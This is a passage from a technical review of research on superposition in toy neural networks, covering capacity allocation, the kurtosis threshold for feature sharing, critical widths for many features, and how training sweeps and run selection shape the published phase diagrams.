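from independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. It maps the features to m hidden numbers, squares each of them, and adds up the squares and a bias, so its output is ‖Wx‖² + b. The loss is the squared difference between this output and y. Scherlis and colleagues call vᵢ the importance of feature i. It is a coefficient in the target and not a weight on an error, but it has a similar effect, since dropping feature i costs an amount proportional to vᵢ².

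Write qᵢ for the squared length ‖Wᵢ‖² and κ for the average of xᵢ⁴. With the best possible bias, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (qᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum measures how far the network's response to each xᵢ² is from its target. The second measures interference. Squaring a mixture of features creates products such as x₁x₂, which do not occur in y, and the overlap between the two features' columns determines how large each product is.

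By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all other features add up to qᵢ²/Cᵢ − qᵢ². Substituting this gives

Σᵢ [(κ − 1)(qᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2qᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)]

Each term now contains only one feature's length and capacity, and the features affect each other only because they must share the m dimensions. The ReLU loss doesn't split up this way because it depends on the signs of the overlaps, which don't affect capacity.

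### Equal marginal benefit

The remaining problem is how to divide the total capacity among the features. Extra capacity never raises the loss, so the best network uses all m dimensions. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss would fall if the feature had slightly more capacity. If two features with capacities strictly between 0 and 1 had different marginal benefits, moving a little capacity to the one with the higher benefit would lower the loss. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions must therefore have the same marginal benefit. A feature with a dedicated dimension may have a higher one, because its capacity cannot go above 1, and a dropped feature may have a lower one, because its capacity cannot go below 0.

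Everything so far holds for any loss in which more capacity never hurts and every division of the budget can be achieved by some matrix. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how the marginal benefit changes as a feature gets more capacity. With diminishing returns, spreading capacity over several features can lower the loss. With increasing returns, moving capacity from one sharing feature to another can always lower the loss, so at the optimum every feature has a capacity of 0 or 1.

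In the quadratic model, the marginal benefit is 2(qᵢ/Cᵢ)². Choosing the best length for each capacity gives

qᵢ/Cᵢ = (κ − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (κ − 3)Cᵢ)

When κ is above 3, the right-hand side falls as Cᵢ grows, so returns diminish. All sharing features then have the same ratio qᵢ/Cᵢ, which we can call τ. Setting Cᵢ to 1 and to 0 in the formula gives the borders between three bands of importance. Features with vᵢ above τ get a dedicated dimension, and those with vᵢ below 2τ/(κ − 1) get nothing. The features in between share, with

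Cᵢ = ((κ − 1)vᵢ/τ − 2) / (κ − 3)

The value of τ is whatever makes the capacities sum to m.

This calculation treats lengths and capacities as free variables, so its solution is achievable only if some matrix has the chosen combination. Scherlis and colleagues prove that for any capacities between 0 and 1 that sum to m, there is a matrix W with those capacities and with squared lengths proportional to them, as the shared band requires. Dedicated columns are perpendicular to all other columns, so they can have any length. Since the loss formula holds for every matrix, no weights can do better than this solution.

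### Why the threshold is a kurtosis of 3

κ is the *kurtosis* of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and it measures how much of the variable's spread comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The loss weights errors in the signal by κ − 1 and interference by 2, so they count equally at κ = 3. The loss is then proportional to the squared distance between WᵀW and the table of targets, and the best solution keeps the m most important features, as in a linear autoencoder. Below 3, returns to capacity increase, and the best solution keeps the same m features. Sharing helps only above 3. The shared band also widens as kurtosis rises, because its upper border is (κ − 1)/2 times its lower one.

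Sparse features have high kurtosis. Suppose a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value z with mean 0. To keep the overall variance at 1, z needs a variance of 1/p, so the nonzero values must be larger the rarer they are. Fourth powers exaggerate this, and the result is

κ = (kurtosis of z) / p

If z is uniform on an interval centered at zero, its kurtosis is 9/5, so κ = 9/(5p). This is above 3 when p is below 0.6.

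Whether features can share also depends on how their values are distributed, not just on sparsity. By the same formula, features that take only the values +c and −c when active would need p below 1/3, while for normally distributed values any p below 1 is enough. Even features that are never zero could share if their distribution had heavy enough tails. Shi and colleagues caution that one has to specify the moment, the centring of the inputs and the objective before applying the threshold to another model. In the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so their mean is not zero and the limit of 0.6 does not apply.

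### One allocation in numbers

This example uses the paper's formulas but is not in the paper. It has four features with importances 3, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, two hidden dimensions, and κ = 9, which corresponds to uniform values with p = 0.2.

Guess that the first feature gets a dimension to itself and the last gets nothing. The middle two must then share the other dimension, so their capacities sum to 1:

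(8 × (1.2 + 0.8)/τ − 4) / 6 = 1

This gives τ = 1.6. The guess is consistent, since 3 is above 1.6 and 0.1 is below the lower border of 2 × 1.6/8 = 0.4.

| Importance | Capacity | Squared length | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 2/3 | 1.07 | 5.12 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.53 | 5.12 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

The loss is 3.07. It would be 5.2 if the network used the dimension only for the second feature and dropped the third. That allocation would be optimal if the features were never zero (κ = 1.8).

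The two sharing features do not get equal parts of their dimension. In the antipodal pair [1, −1], they would.

### The calculated diagram and the trained one

Scherlis and colleagues use six features and three hidden neurons for their main phase diagram. Five features have importance 1, and the sixth has importance V. Their formulas then imply that the sixth feature gets a dedicated dimension when V is at least 5(κ − 1)/(2κ + 4) and is dropped when V is at most 10/(3κ + 1).

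At κ = 3, both borders are at V = 1. At κ = 9, the sixth feature shares when V is between 0.36 and 1.82. At κ = 36 (uniform values with p = 0.05), it shares when V is between 0.09 and 2.30. A feature more than 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension, however sparse the data.

The calculated diagram therefore has a line at V = 1 for dense data, where the sixth feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1. The line ends at κ = 3 and opens into a wedge where the capacity changes gradually. At the tip of the wedge, every allocation that uses all three dimensions is optimal. Scherlis and colleagues compare this to a physical system in which a line of first-order transitions ends at a critical point.

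The wedge also has definite borders, but only because capacity stops changing once it reaches 0 or 1. Capacity doesn't jump there, whereas the weights in the three-candidate ReLU calculation jump at every border. The two diagrams therefore share a general layout of dropped, shared and dedicated regions, but not the kind of transition between them.

Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks over the same range of sparsity and importance. They report the predicted pattern, in which features change sharply from dropped to dedicated at low sparsity and more smoothly, through sharing, at high sparsity. This is some evidence that ordinary training gets near the optimum of the quadratic loss, but the comparison is by eye. The paper gives no numerical measure of fit and does not name the optimizer, so readers cannot tell how often individual runs missed the optimum.

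### Changing the activation function

In a comment published alongside the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the phase diagrams "look quite different depending on the activation function". Scherlis and colleagues later tested three functions: the square, the ReLU and the GeLU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. They trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues with each function, once with six features in three dimensions and once with six in five. They did the same with their own model, changing the function in the target as well as in the network.

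Their own model's diagrams all had the same general shape, while the autoencoder's differed more. The autoencoder's diagrams had a large region where the varied feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, presumably because the feature belonged to an antipodal pair. The region where the feature shared dimensions was also wider, though the axes may account for part of the extra width, since v is squared in the quadratic loss but I is not squared in the autoencoder's loss. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in the autoencoder shared dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions.

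For the ReLU, a rough calculation suggests that the optimum behaves the same way, so that last result need not be a failure of training. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlap with one another. Three dimensions can therefore hold six features as three antipodal pairs, with errors only when both members of a pair are active. If the important feature gets a dimension to itself, the other five must share a plane, where only four can avoid positive overlap. Either the network drops one of the five or some of them overlap positively, and both cause errors even when only one feature is active.

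So a dedicated dimension adds loss proportional to p, while sharing adds about p²I/6 for a very important feature. Sharing gives the lower loss until I is of the order of 1/p, which can be large. With five dimensions, dedicating one to the important feature leaves four for the other five features. Those five fit if two of them share a dimension as an antipodal pair, so there is no reason to make the important feature share.

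Differences in results between activation functions don't show whether the optimizer matters. Changing the activation function changes the loss surface, so even a perfect optimizer would produce a different diagram. The new surface also has different basins of attraction, so a trained diagram may shift both because the optimum changed and because the basins did.

### Large blocks and small polytopes

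Scherlis and colleagues also work out which matrices use the whole budget, so that the capacities sum to exactly m. In every such matrix, the columns fall into *blocks* at right angles to one another, and the columns within a block spread evenly over all its dimensions (WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity within the block). An antipodal pair is a one-dimensional block, and a triangle or pentagon is a two-dimensional one. This description covers both the small polygons and polyhedra of the ReLU model, whose features cluster at fixed fractions of a dimension, and much larger, less regular arrangements.

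Within a block, squared lengths are proportional to capacities. One large block can divide its dimensions among its features in any proportions, but the capacities then determine all the lengths up to a common scale. With many small blocks, each block can have its own scale, but the capacities within it must sum to a whole number. The optimum of the quadratic model already has qᵢ = τCᵢ for all sharing features, so using one large block does not increase the loss, and the networks of Scherlis and colleagues have one. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the ReLU model forms small blocks because it benefits when lengths can vary more freely.

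The signs of the overlaps offer a second explanation, at least for very sparse data. Six nonzero columns in three dimensions can avoid positive overlaps only if they form three antipodal pairs at right angles. Any other arrangement has some positive interference, which increases a ReLU network's loss even when only one feature is active. The quadratic loss doesn't depend on the signs of the overlaps. For six equally important features, it is the same for three antipodal pairs as for six columns along the axes that join opposite corners of an icosahedron. In the icosahedral arrangement, all squared overlaps are 1/5 of the maximum, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 5 × 1/5) = 1/2, the same as in an antipodal pair.

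The optimum of the quadratic model determines how much of a dimension each feature gets, but it does not always determine the geometry. Two runs could both reach the lowest possible loss but end with different tables of overlaps, depending on where they started.

### Whether training would get there

The kurtosis result concerns an optimum, as Shi and colleagues point out, and does not show that training reaches it. For two features in one dimension, the quadratic loss is simple enough to check this directly, although Scherlis and colleagues do not do so. With W = [a, w], the loss is

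(κ − 1)[(a² − v₁)² + (w² − v₂)²] + 4a²w²

The loss depends only on the squares of the weights, so this network, unlike one with a ReLU, cannot start with the wrong signs. For κ above 3, the loss is a convex function of a² and w², and every local minimum is a global one. Gradient descent with small steps should find the optimum from almost any starting point.

For κ below 3, the bowl turns into a saddle. Keeping only the first feature and keeping only the second are then both local minima, as long as v₁/v₂ lies between (κ − 1)/2 and 2/(κ − 1). For uniform features that are never zero, this range is 0.4 to 2.5. If the less important feature starts with a much larger weight, it can keep the dimension permanently. In this small case, the gradual part of the calculated diagram should hold for any competent optimizer, but the change at V = 1 could look less sharp in single training runs. The calculation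 does not show what happens with more features and dimensions.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained ReLU toy models come close to using their whole capacity budget. It proves that if they use all of it, the features organise into evenly spread blocks, and it argues that these arrangements are stable under gradient flow. This would explain why tidy geometry appears so often in trained networks. But using the whole budget does not make a solution optimal. In one dimension, any nonzero W uses the whole budget, including the confused solution, where a ReLU network without a bias can get stuck even when the antipodal pair has a much lower loss.

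## Theories of the optimum with many features

The exact method of Scherlis and colleagues does not work for the ReLU loss, because that loss depends on the signs of the overlaps. With thousands of features, however, the interference in each output is a sum of many small contributions and behaves much like random noise. The loss then depends on the size of this noise and hardly at all on its exact make-up. Researchers have used this to minimise over three or four numbers instead of millions of weights, and have compared the result with trained networks.

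### Ten thousand equal features

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on n = 10,000 features with equal importance and equal activation density p. They varied the width m, the number of hidden dimensions. In their main experiment, an input has Ē = 50 active features on average, so p = 0.005. The values of active features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and the loss is the average squared error per feature.

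Each run took 30,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with 10,000 fresh inputs at every step. The columns started at length 1 in random directions, and the biases started at zero.

At small widths, the trained networks sorted the features into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another. In one group the columns had lengths of order 1, and in the other they had almost vanished. As the width increased, the represented group grew until, at a *critical width* m\*, it contained every feature. To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use

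r = (Σᵢ sᵢ²)² / Σᵢ sᵢ⁴

where sᵢ is the length of column i. If k columns share one length and the rest are zero, then r = k. In the trained networks r was always larger than m, so they used superposition on both sides of the transition. The loss fell slowly with width below m\* and roughly as 1/m above it.

Unlike the jumps in the two-feature calculation, this transition is continuous, because r/n climbs to 1 gradually.

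### Minimising over the number represented

To explain the transition, Guo and colleagues assume that the network represents r features, all with the same column length s and bias b, and drops the other n − r. A dropped feature costs its variance, which is about 0.0066 here. For a represented feature, the number that reaches the ReLU is s²(xᵢ + η) + b, where η is the interference. They treat η as Gaussian noise with mean zero and a variance of

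(number of active represented features) × 4/3 × (r − m)/(m(r − 1))

The 4/3 is the mean square of an active feature. The last fraction is the *Welch bound*, the lowest possible average squared overlap between r columns of length 1 in m dimensions. Three columns in a plane attain it when they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The formula therefore assumes that the network spreads its columns as evenly as possible. For each r, Guo and colleagues find the best s and b numerically, then choose the r with the lowest total loss.

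For very sparse data, the result simplifies. Inactive features outnumber active ones by about 1/p to 1, so the bias must be low enough to stop the noise from leaking through the ReLU on nearly all of them. With Gaussian noise, this takes a bias of about √(2 log(1/p)) standard deviations below zero, or 3.3 for p = 0.005. The same bias distorts the active features, and this distortion is the main cost. To leading order, it comes to

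2σ²p² (r/m) log(1/p)

per represented feature, where σ² = 1/3 is the variance of an active feature's value.

This cost rises with r because every represented feature adds noise to the others. A network with the lowest loss therefore stops adding features well before a represented feature costs as much as a dropped one. Below the critical width, the average represented feature costs half as much as a dropped one, and the extra noise from one more feature accounts for the other half. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r/n = m/m\*, with

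m\* = Ē log(n/Ē)

For other distributions of active values, the formula has an additional constant factor. With Ē = 50 and n = 10,000, the formula gives a critical width of 265.

### Where the predictions fit and where they miss

The numerically computed r and loss follow the trained networks closely across widths. When Guo and colleagues also varied Ē, the predicted border followed the trained one, and the transitions lined up once they divided each width by Ē log(n/Ē). The leading-order formula is less accurate, giving a width of 265 where they count their trained networks as fully representing from 350. It also predicts that m\* rises with the variance of the active values, but m\* falls in the trained networks and in the full numerical calculation.

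This is good evidence that the results for the loss and the number of represented features describe the best solution rather than the path of gradient descent. The calculation does not use starting weights or a learning rate, and Guo and colleagues did not fit any constants to the training runs. If training regularly stopped far from the best r, the predicted and trained curves should differ.

Above the critical width, the trained networks have a slightly lower loss than the predicted minimum. The prediction uses Gaussian interference, but interference in the trained networks is only approximately Gaussian. Their columns are arranged so that large positive interference is rarer than large negative interference, and only positive interference gets through the ReLU. Replacing the Gaussian with the overlaps measured in trained networks nearly eliminates the gap, which also shrinks as m/n approaches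 zero. Because trained networks can have a loss below the predicted minimum, the prediction is not a lower bound and can't rule out an arrangement that does better than the trained networks.

Below the critical width, training does introduce a small error. The best bias for a dropped feature is the feature's mean, 0.005, but trained biases typically settle at negative values, where the output and the gradient on the bias are both zero. These networks are therefore not exactly at the loss optimum, although the excess loss is only p² per dropped feature, less than 0.4% of the loss from dropping it.

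The same mechanism could have a larger effect by keeping a dropped feature dropped, even if the network could lower its loss by representing it again. Once a feature has a very short column and a negative bias, its output is zero for every input, so no gradient arrives through that output. The column can still affect other outputs when the feature is active, but mostly by adding interference, so training should tend to shrink it further. By this argument, which Guo and colleagues do not make, networks with different numbers of dropped features could all be stable end points.

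Predicted and trained r match, which suggests that training still ends near the best number. Guo and colleagues also repeated several settings with ten seeds and found differences too small to see in their plots, and they found no change when they extended runs to 50,000 steps. But the standard runs all used the same optimizer and started from columns of length 1, so the agreement between seeds shows only that the random draw hardly matters for r and the loss under this procedure. A network with much smaller starting weights might drop a different number of features.

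A more basic objection is that Guo and colleagues modelled the minimum on the two groups they saw in their trained networks. If a better arrangement exists that training never finds, it would be absent from both the networks and the model, and the two curves would still agree.

Guo and colleagues' experiments with unequal features show how this can happen. When some features are active more often than others, the simplest form of their theory predicts, for wide networks and sparse data, a loss that depends only on the average frequency. The trained networks' loss instead fell as the frequencies became less equal, because the networks gave frequent features more of the hidden space. In this case, training found a better solution than any in the family the theory considered. Guo and colleagues then extended the theory to allow unequal shares. The extended theory correctly predicted the direction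 of the changes in column length, bias and share but overestimated their size.

### Weights built by hand

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) tested a similar theory by constructing weights without training and comparing their loss with that of trained networks. Their network has separate encoding and decoding matrices, whose product takes the place of WᵀW. All features have the same importance and activation density.

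In one trained network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries of this product were all within about 0.01 of 1.29, and the biases were all about −0.18. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise around zero. The differences between features generally shrank as the number of features rose to 8,192. Cowsik and colleagues therefore described the whole network by three numbers: the shared diagonal entry, the shared bias and the standard deviation of the interference.

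More noise always makes reconstruction worse, so the best network in this family has the least noise. Cowsik and colleagues prove that, with the diagonal entries scaled to 1, the average variance of the interference is at least

(p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

which is the Welch bound in another form. A product of two matrices attains it only if it is symmetric and all its m nonzero eigenvalues are equal. One shared matrix can produce such a product too, so within this family separate matrices bring no advantage.

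To build weights that attain the bound, they used a *Hadamard matrix*, a square table of +1s and −1s whose columns are perpendicular to one another. They kept m of its n columns. Each row of the remaining table, divided by √m, gives the direction of one feature. The table of overlaps between these directions has repeating patterns like a carpet's, which explains the paper's title. They chose the diagonal value and the bias numerically. Over a range of compression ratios m/n, the hand-built and trained networks had essentially the same loss.

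This comparison is stronger than one between a formula and a trained network, because the hand-built weights exist and anyone can measure their loss. It shows that training does as well as a carefully designed symmetric solution. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that the trained networks have learned the optimal symmetric algorithm. That conclusion depends heavily on the restriction to symmetric solutions, which they assumed because they had seen trained networks treat every feature alike. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call the analysis heuristic in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*.

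The three numbers are also sufficient only when there are many features. An example with four features in two dimensions, which is not in the paper, shows why. One choice of two Hadamard columns gives the directions (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), each divided by √2, which form two antipodal pairs. Another choice, with the same scaling, gives (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the features coincide in pairs and the network cannot distinguish the two features in each pair. Both choices have the same diagonal entries and interference variance, but the first works far better with a ReLU on sparse data. In a large network with randomly chosen Hadamard columns, each output receives many small overlaps of both signs, so the differences between choices average out. The theory therefore does not apply to the pairs and pentagons in the original diagrams.

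### One problem, two proposed minima

If all diagonal entries are equal, the network cannot drop some features and keep others, so the Persian rug theory excludes the split that Guo and colleagues found at small widths. Their family of solutions includes cases with and without dropped features, since r can equal n. Below the critical width, the lowest-loss solution in that family drops a group of features.

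Their leading-order formula gives an estimate of the difference in loss. At half the critical width, dropping half the features gives 75% of the loss from dropping all of them, while representing every feature with columns near length 1 gives 100%. Shortening the columns can lower the symmetric solution's loss, so the real gap is smaller. But if the formula is roughly right, the hand-built weights are optimal only within their family. The list of candidates for two features, which left out the confused solution, had the same weakness.

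The two papers' results for trained networks also seem to conflict. Cowsik and colleagues report that the differences between diagonal entries fade as n increases, at every p and m/n in their diagram. Guo and colleagues see a clear split into groups with 10,000 features. The separate decoding matrix might explain this, or the papers may have looked at different distances below the critical width. They also used different stopping rules. Cowsik and colleagues stopped training when the average loss over 100 batches was no longer below the average over the previous 100, and noise could trigger that rule before a slow separation into groups had finished. If the stopping rule or the starting weights are responsible, even the number of represented features would depend on the path of gradient descent at small widths, but neither paper tests this.

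Loss curves do little to distinguish the two kinds of solution. Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all columns must have the same length, so it cannot drop individual features. Its loss curve has the same trend as the ordinary network's and a similar bend. A theory can therefore match the trained loss fairly well while describing the wrong kind of solution.

### From a full capacity budget to geometry

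The nearly full capacity budgets reported in *Spectral Superposition* come from 3,200 toy models, each with 1,024 equally important features. The models cover 32 widths from 16 to 512 and 50 sparsities from 0 to 0.99, with two seeds for each combination. The paper's main theorem assumes that total capacity is exactly m and does not address the value of the loss.

The proof builds on the argument that limits the total capacity to m, which caps each feature's capacity at its *leverage score*, the squared length of a projection. If the capacities add up to m, each one must equal its leverage score. This happens only when WWᵀ multiplies the column Wᵢ by a number λ. Columns with different values of λ are then perpendicular, and columns with the same value form a *tight frame*, one of the evenly spread blocks that Scherlis and colleagues described.

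One easily checked consequence is that, within a block, a feature's capacity must equal its squared length divided by λ. Across about 3.3 million trained features, this relation fit better at low sparsity than at high sparsity, where a few features extended over several blocks.

The theorem does not involve the ReLU, the data or the loss, so it cannot explain why the capacities of trained networks add up to nearly m. The two theories of the loss offer an explanation for large networks with equal features. The arrangements with the least noise are tight frames, and each of the r represented features then has a capacity of m/r, for a total of m.

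A narrow network can also nearly fill its capacity budget without any training. For n columns of length 1 in random directions, the capacities add up to about nm/(n + m − 1). With 1,024 features, that is 98.6% of the maximum at m = 16 but only 67% at m = 512. The evidence that training improves the geometry therefore comes from the wide networks in the sweep. The paper's account of why these arrangements persist during training remains a hypothesis.

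### Many arrangements with nearly the same loss

Requiring the columns to form a tight frame does not usually determine their arrangement. *Spectral Superposition* notes that the exception is the simplex, which has one more column than there are dimensions, such as the triangle in a plane. For 10,000 columns of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, counting equations against unknowns leaves about nine million independent ways to change the overlaps while keeping the frame tight. The variance of the interference, averaged over features, is the same for all of these arrangements.

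The actual losses differ slightly, as the non-Gaussian interference in trained networks shows, but an experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that training the directions gains little. They froze the columns in their random starting directions and trained only one shared length and one shared bias. The loss curve again followed the same trend as the ordinary network's. By their formulas, random directions for 10,000 columns produce about 4% more noise variance than a tight frame at m = 350 and 11% more at m = 1,000, so training the directions reduces the noise only modestly at these widths.

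Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach a compatible result without training or minimising anything. They consider features that are either 0 or 1 and ask whether the ReLU outputs are nonzero for exactly the active features. They prove that, for any nearly tight set of columns with small enough overlaps, a suitable bias achieves this with high probability as long as the expected number of active features is well below m/log n. The required width is therefore of order Ē log n, close to the critical width. This shows that many different arrangements would work, but not that full representation is optimal above that width or impossible below it.

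The starting weights and the training rule thus largely determine the arrangement. Below the critical width, they also largely determine which features get represented. With equal features, swapping a represented feature for a dropped one leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can determine how many features the network keeps but not which ones. Results about r and the loss are much more likely to describe the optimum than results about whether an individual feature is represented or how it overlaps with others.

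### A bound over all weights

To prove that a trained network is optimal, one would need a lower bound on the loss that holds for every W. Cowsik and colleagues derive a lower bound of order p²n/m for a wide class of decoders, but they assume that all features are treated alike and that the interference is Gaussian.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* proves a bound without such assumptions about the weights, though for an activation function with an odd power q, such as 3, instead of the ReLU. The theorem limits how far the best network can reduce the loss below that of always outputting zero. This improvement is at most of order pm without superposition and at most of order pm^q with it. The proof lets the decoder use any linear combination of all m^q products of q hidden numbers, which is more freedom than it really has. Each product can improve the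 loss by at most order p, so no choice of W can improve it by more than order pm^q.

An explicit set of nearly perpendicular columns reaches the same order when p is below about 1/m^q and there are more than m^q features. For q = 3 and m = 10, the improvement in loss from superposition is then on the order of 1,000p instead of 10p. In numerical optimisations with 6,000 features, the best losses followed the predicted slope at small p, but the results at larger p were unclear.

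The theorem gives a kind of guarantee that the ReLU theories lack, but it is too coarse to show that a particular network is optimal. Its constants are unspecified, so two networks whose improvements differ by a factor of two could both satisfy it.

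## Sweeps of trained networks

No known bound is tight enough to prove that a particular network is optimal, so most of the evidence about the original diagrams comes from training many networks on a grid of settings and examining the solutions they reach. What such a sweep shows depends on how many runs the researchers made at each point, which ones they kept and how long they trained.

### Which runs the figures show

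For the phase diagram with two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the results of the other nine. For an experiment with five features in two dimensions, they fitted each model several times and kept only the fit with the lowest loss.

They selected much harder for a variant with a second ReLU, in the hidden layer:

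h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In this variant, rotating the hidden layer changes the output, so individual neurons are meaningful. Elhage and colleagues used ten features, five neurons and importances of 0.75ⁱ. For each diagram, they trained 1,000 models and drew the one with the lowest loss. They say that typical solutions are often similar, but that choosing the lowest-loss model reveals more structure.

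The table shows how much these rules matter, assuming that a fixed share of single runs reaches the best solution and all other runs end with a higher loss.

| Single runs that reach the best solution | Share of the nine kept runs that did so | Chance that the best of 10 did so | Chance that the best of 1,000 did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 56% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
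| 10% | 11% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | over 99.9% |

Showing only the best run makes a figure closer to the optimum than a typical run would be. With 1,000 runs, the figure will almost certainly show the best solution that gradient descent can reach, even if only one run in a hundred reaches it. The figure would look the same if nearly every run reached it, so a reader can't tell how often training succeeds. The two-feature diagram discards the worst of ten runs, which has little effect, so it is close to a picture of ordinary training.

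Averaging over runs creates a different problem. If the data are dense and the two features are equally important, dropping either one works equally well, and the starting weights decide which one a run keeps. The average length of the extra feature's column would then be about one half, although no single run has a column of that length. McGrath attributed the blur around the triple point to minima that move smoothly, but averaging over different outcomes would blur the same part of the diagram.

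### The pentagon that collapses

In the five-feature experiment, all features have importance 1. When they all have an activation density of 0.05, the best fit is a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues then varied the density of one feature. The other four arrows moved away from that feature's arrow when it was active more often and closed in when it was active less often. When the feature became rare enough, its arrow shrank to zero and the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs.

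This follows from the loss formulas. Dropping a feature with density q adds about q/3 to the loss, so the benefit of representing it shrinks as it gets rarer. But in the pentagon, its output receives positive interference whenever one of its neighbours is active, and the neighbours are still active 5% of the time. The two antipodal pairs have no positive interference, and their total loss, including the dropped feature, is about 0.0017 + q/3. For small enough q, this is lower than the pentagon's loss.

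Many of the fits missed the best solution. Elhage and colleagues plotted these suboptimal fits alongside the best ones, which gave each geometry its own curve of loss against density. The two curves cross at the density where the best solution changes, which confirms that the change is first-order in trained networks as well as in calculation.

The same failures are also evidence about the path of gradient descent. A geometry's loss curve is visible beyond the crossing only if some runs still end in that geometry after it has stopped being the best. Near the crossing, training can therefore end in either solution, as on a curve with two valleys. The switch from pentagon to pairs is sharp when only the lowest-loss fits are kept, but a figure made from one run per density would probably have a ragged border. Elhage and colleagues do not report what share of fits failed.

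*Toy Models of Superposition* warns anyone repeating the experiment that using gradient descent with two hidden dimensions is "a lot harder than even just having three dimensions". It also reports that the five-neuron models with a hidden ReLU were hard to optimize, and that another model, trained to compute absolute values, learned more easily with more neurons.

The difference between two and three dimensions has a plausible geometric explanation. In a plane, a misplaced arrow may have to swing past another arrow, causing strong positive interference as it passes, whereas in three dimensions it can go around.

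In one dimension, a feature's weight can change sign only by passing through zero, which is why half of all runs would miss the antipodal pair in the earlier example with zero biases and one active feature per input. Negative biases would not help, because when the second weight w is zero, the second output is also zero and w receives no gradient to move it to the other sign.

This argument is not from the paper, and it is only approximate for real training, where larger steps and random batches may push w across zero. But if half the runs got stuck, about four of the nine kept runs at each very sparse point would have ended in something other than an antipodal pair. The trained diagram resembles the calculated one, which suggests that fewer than half got stuck, but the individual losses would be needed to tell how many fewer.

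### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained larger models, with n = 400 equally important features and m = 30 hidden dimensions, over a range of sparsities. The columns of W have length close to 1 for represented features and near 0 for the rest, so the sum of all squared weights, ‖W‖², is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing m by this sum gives the number of dimensions per represented feature.

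As the data get sparser, this number does not fall steadily. It has a plateau at 1 and another at 1/2, where the features form antipodal pairs. The dimensionalities of individual features also cluster at particular fractions:

| Feature dimensionality | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions) |
| 2/3 | Triangle (three in two) |
| 1/2 | Antipodal pair (two in one) |
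| 2/5 | Pentagon (five in two) |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (eight in three) |
| 0 | Dropped |

There is no cluster at 1. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to the dense data at that end of the range, where individual features are no better as directions than mixtures of features. There is also no cluster at 3/5, where five features would fall if they shared three dimensions equally. The five features instead form a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with an antipodal pair at right angles to it, so their dots appear at 2/3 and 1/2.

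It is tempting to read the clusters as a list of optimal arrangements, but some of them cannot be optimal for sparse data. The following argument is not in the paper. Groups of features at right angles do not interfere with each other, so their losses simply add up. Suppose a network contains a triangle and has dropped at least one feature. Two antipodal pairs would fit in the triangle's two dimensions and hold four features instead of three. Their loss is 2p²/3. The triangle and the dropped feature together cost at least p/3 − p²/4, the variance of the dropped feature, even if the triangle itself were free of errors. The two pairs are therefore better whenever

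2p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

or p < 4/11. At sparsities above about 0.64, a network with a triangle and a dropped feature has missed the loss optimum. The same comparison between a tetrahedron and three antipodal pairs rules out the tetrahedron for p < 4/9, provided the network has dropped at least two features. It does not rule out pentagons, since they hold more features per dimension than pairs do.

Mixtures of shapes are suspicious too. While there are features to spare, only dimensions are scarce, so the best network built from separate shapes would fill all 30 dimensions with whichever shape saves the most loss per dimension. Thirty is divisible by one, two and three, so none of the shapes in the table would leave a remainder. Triangles next to antipodal pairs would be optimal only if the two shapes tied. (Once a network represents all 400 features, it has no more to add, and a mixture can be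 best.)

These clusters are good evidence that training tends to end in one of a few regular arrangements, but much weaker evidence that it ends in the best one, because the scatter plot shows dimensionalities rather than losses. The result fits the selection reading.

In a comment on the paper, co-authors Tom Henighan and Chris Olah add that the structure is often cleaner when more features share the same dimensions, especially at high sparsity. Longer training also seems to make it cleaner. Adding features changes the problem, so it could also change the optimum. Longer training leaves the optimum unchanged, so at least some of the untidiness between the clusters must come from runs that had not finished training.

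The fractions also don't show which features a network represents. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compares pairs of toy models that differ only in their starting weights. Each model has 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 hidden dimensions. The two models represented overlapping but different sets of features, and the overlap was larger with more hidden dimensions. They also spread the shared features over their neurons differently, though part of this difference may be trivial, because rotating the hidden layer of the basic toy model changes every neuron without changing any output. A figure drawn from the best run alone would show only one of these sets of features.

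### What the replications establish

Several outside researchers repeated parts of the work before publication, and Elhage and colleagues printed their comments with the paper. The replicators wrote their own code from an early draft, so a bug in the original code is unlikely to explain the results.

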